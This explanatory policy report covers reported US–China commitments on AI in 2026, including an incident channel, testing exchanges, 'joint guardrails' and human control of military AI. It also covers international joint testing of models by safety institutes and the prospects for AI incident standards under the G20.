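The United States and China have made more progress on warning each other about AI accidents than on safety standards. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left chip export controls aside. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

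After a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in Washington, both governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI. The White House gave no starting date for the channel and, according to the Greek site InfoCom, did not define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed the dialogue but said that the United Nations should remain the main forum for AI governance (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)).

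Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help them agree on a common minimum standard, but it would not oblige either country to test anything.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. That day, Trump told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

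Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026), an NPR report, notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) goes further, but the NPR report does not mention a minimum. Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules but not to a deal between two powers.

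Bessent also said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which he described as a ban on launching any "major military operation" without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report). No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

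| Reported commitment | Who has confirmed it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Starting date, triggers, information to share |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments | Any duty to act on it |
| Exchange on testing before release | Bessent, as an expectation | Chinese confirmation |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | Content, timing, method |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent; Xi spoke of human control in general | A text, definitions, monitoring |

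The military commitment would be among the hardest to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they would still have to decide what counts as a major operation. An observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer considered the order or approved a machine's recommendation within a second.

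The incident channel could be useful sooner. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the break-in for 29 days before it told Australia. A channel between governments would shorten such a delay only if companies had to tell their own government first, and no US federal law requires that.

### Testing together, and the G20

Government institutes have cooperated more closely on the tests themselves. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes, without China. For its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1. Late that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

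When two institutes run the same test on the same model and get different scores, they learn how much the score depends on who runs the test. Each needs to know this before it can safely rely on the other's results. But joint testing is voluntary, and an institute's agreement on how to run a test does not oblige its government to accept another country's approval.

The UK holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and could use it to bring more countries into this work. The group includes the United States, China, the EU and Saudi Arabia, but not Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Its declarations are not binding, and it decides by consensus, so one government opposed to global regulation could block a common minimum. Members might more easily accept a shared definition of a serious AI incident or a standard form for reporting one. Either would help regulators in different countries compare what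 they know without requiring them to adopt the same safety rules.
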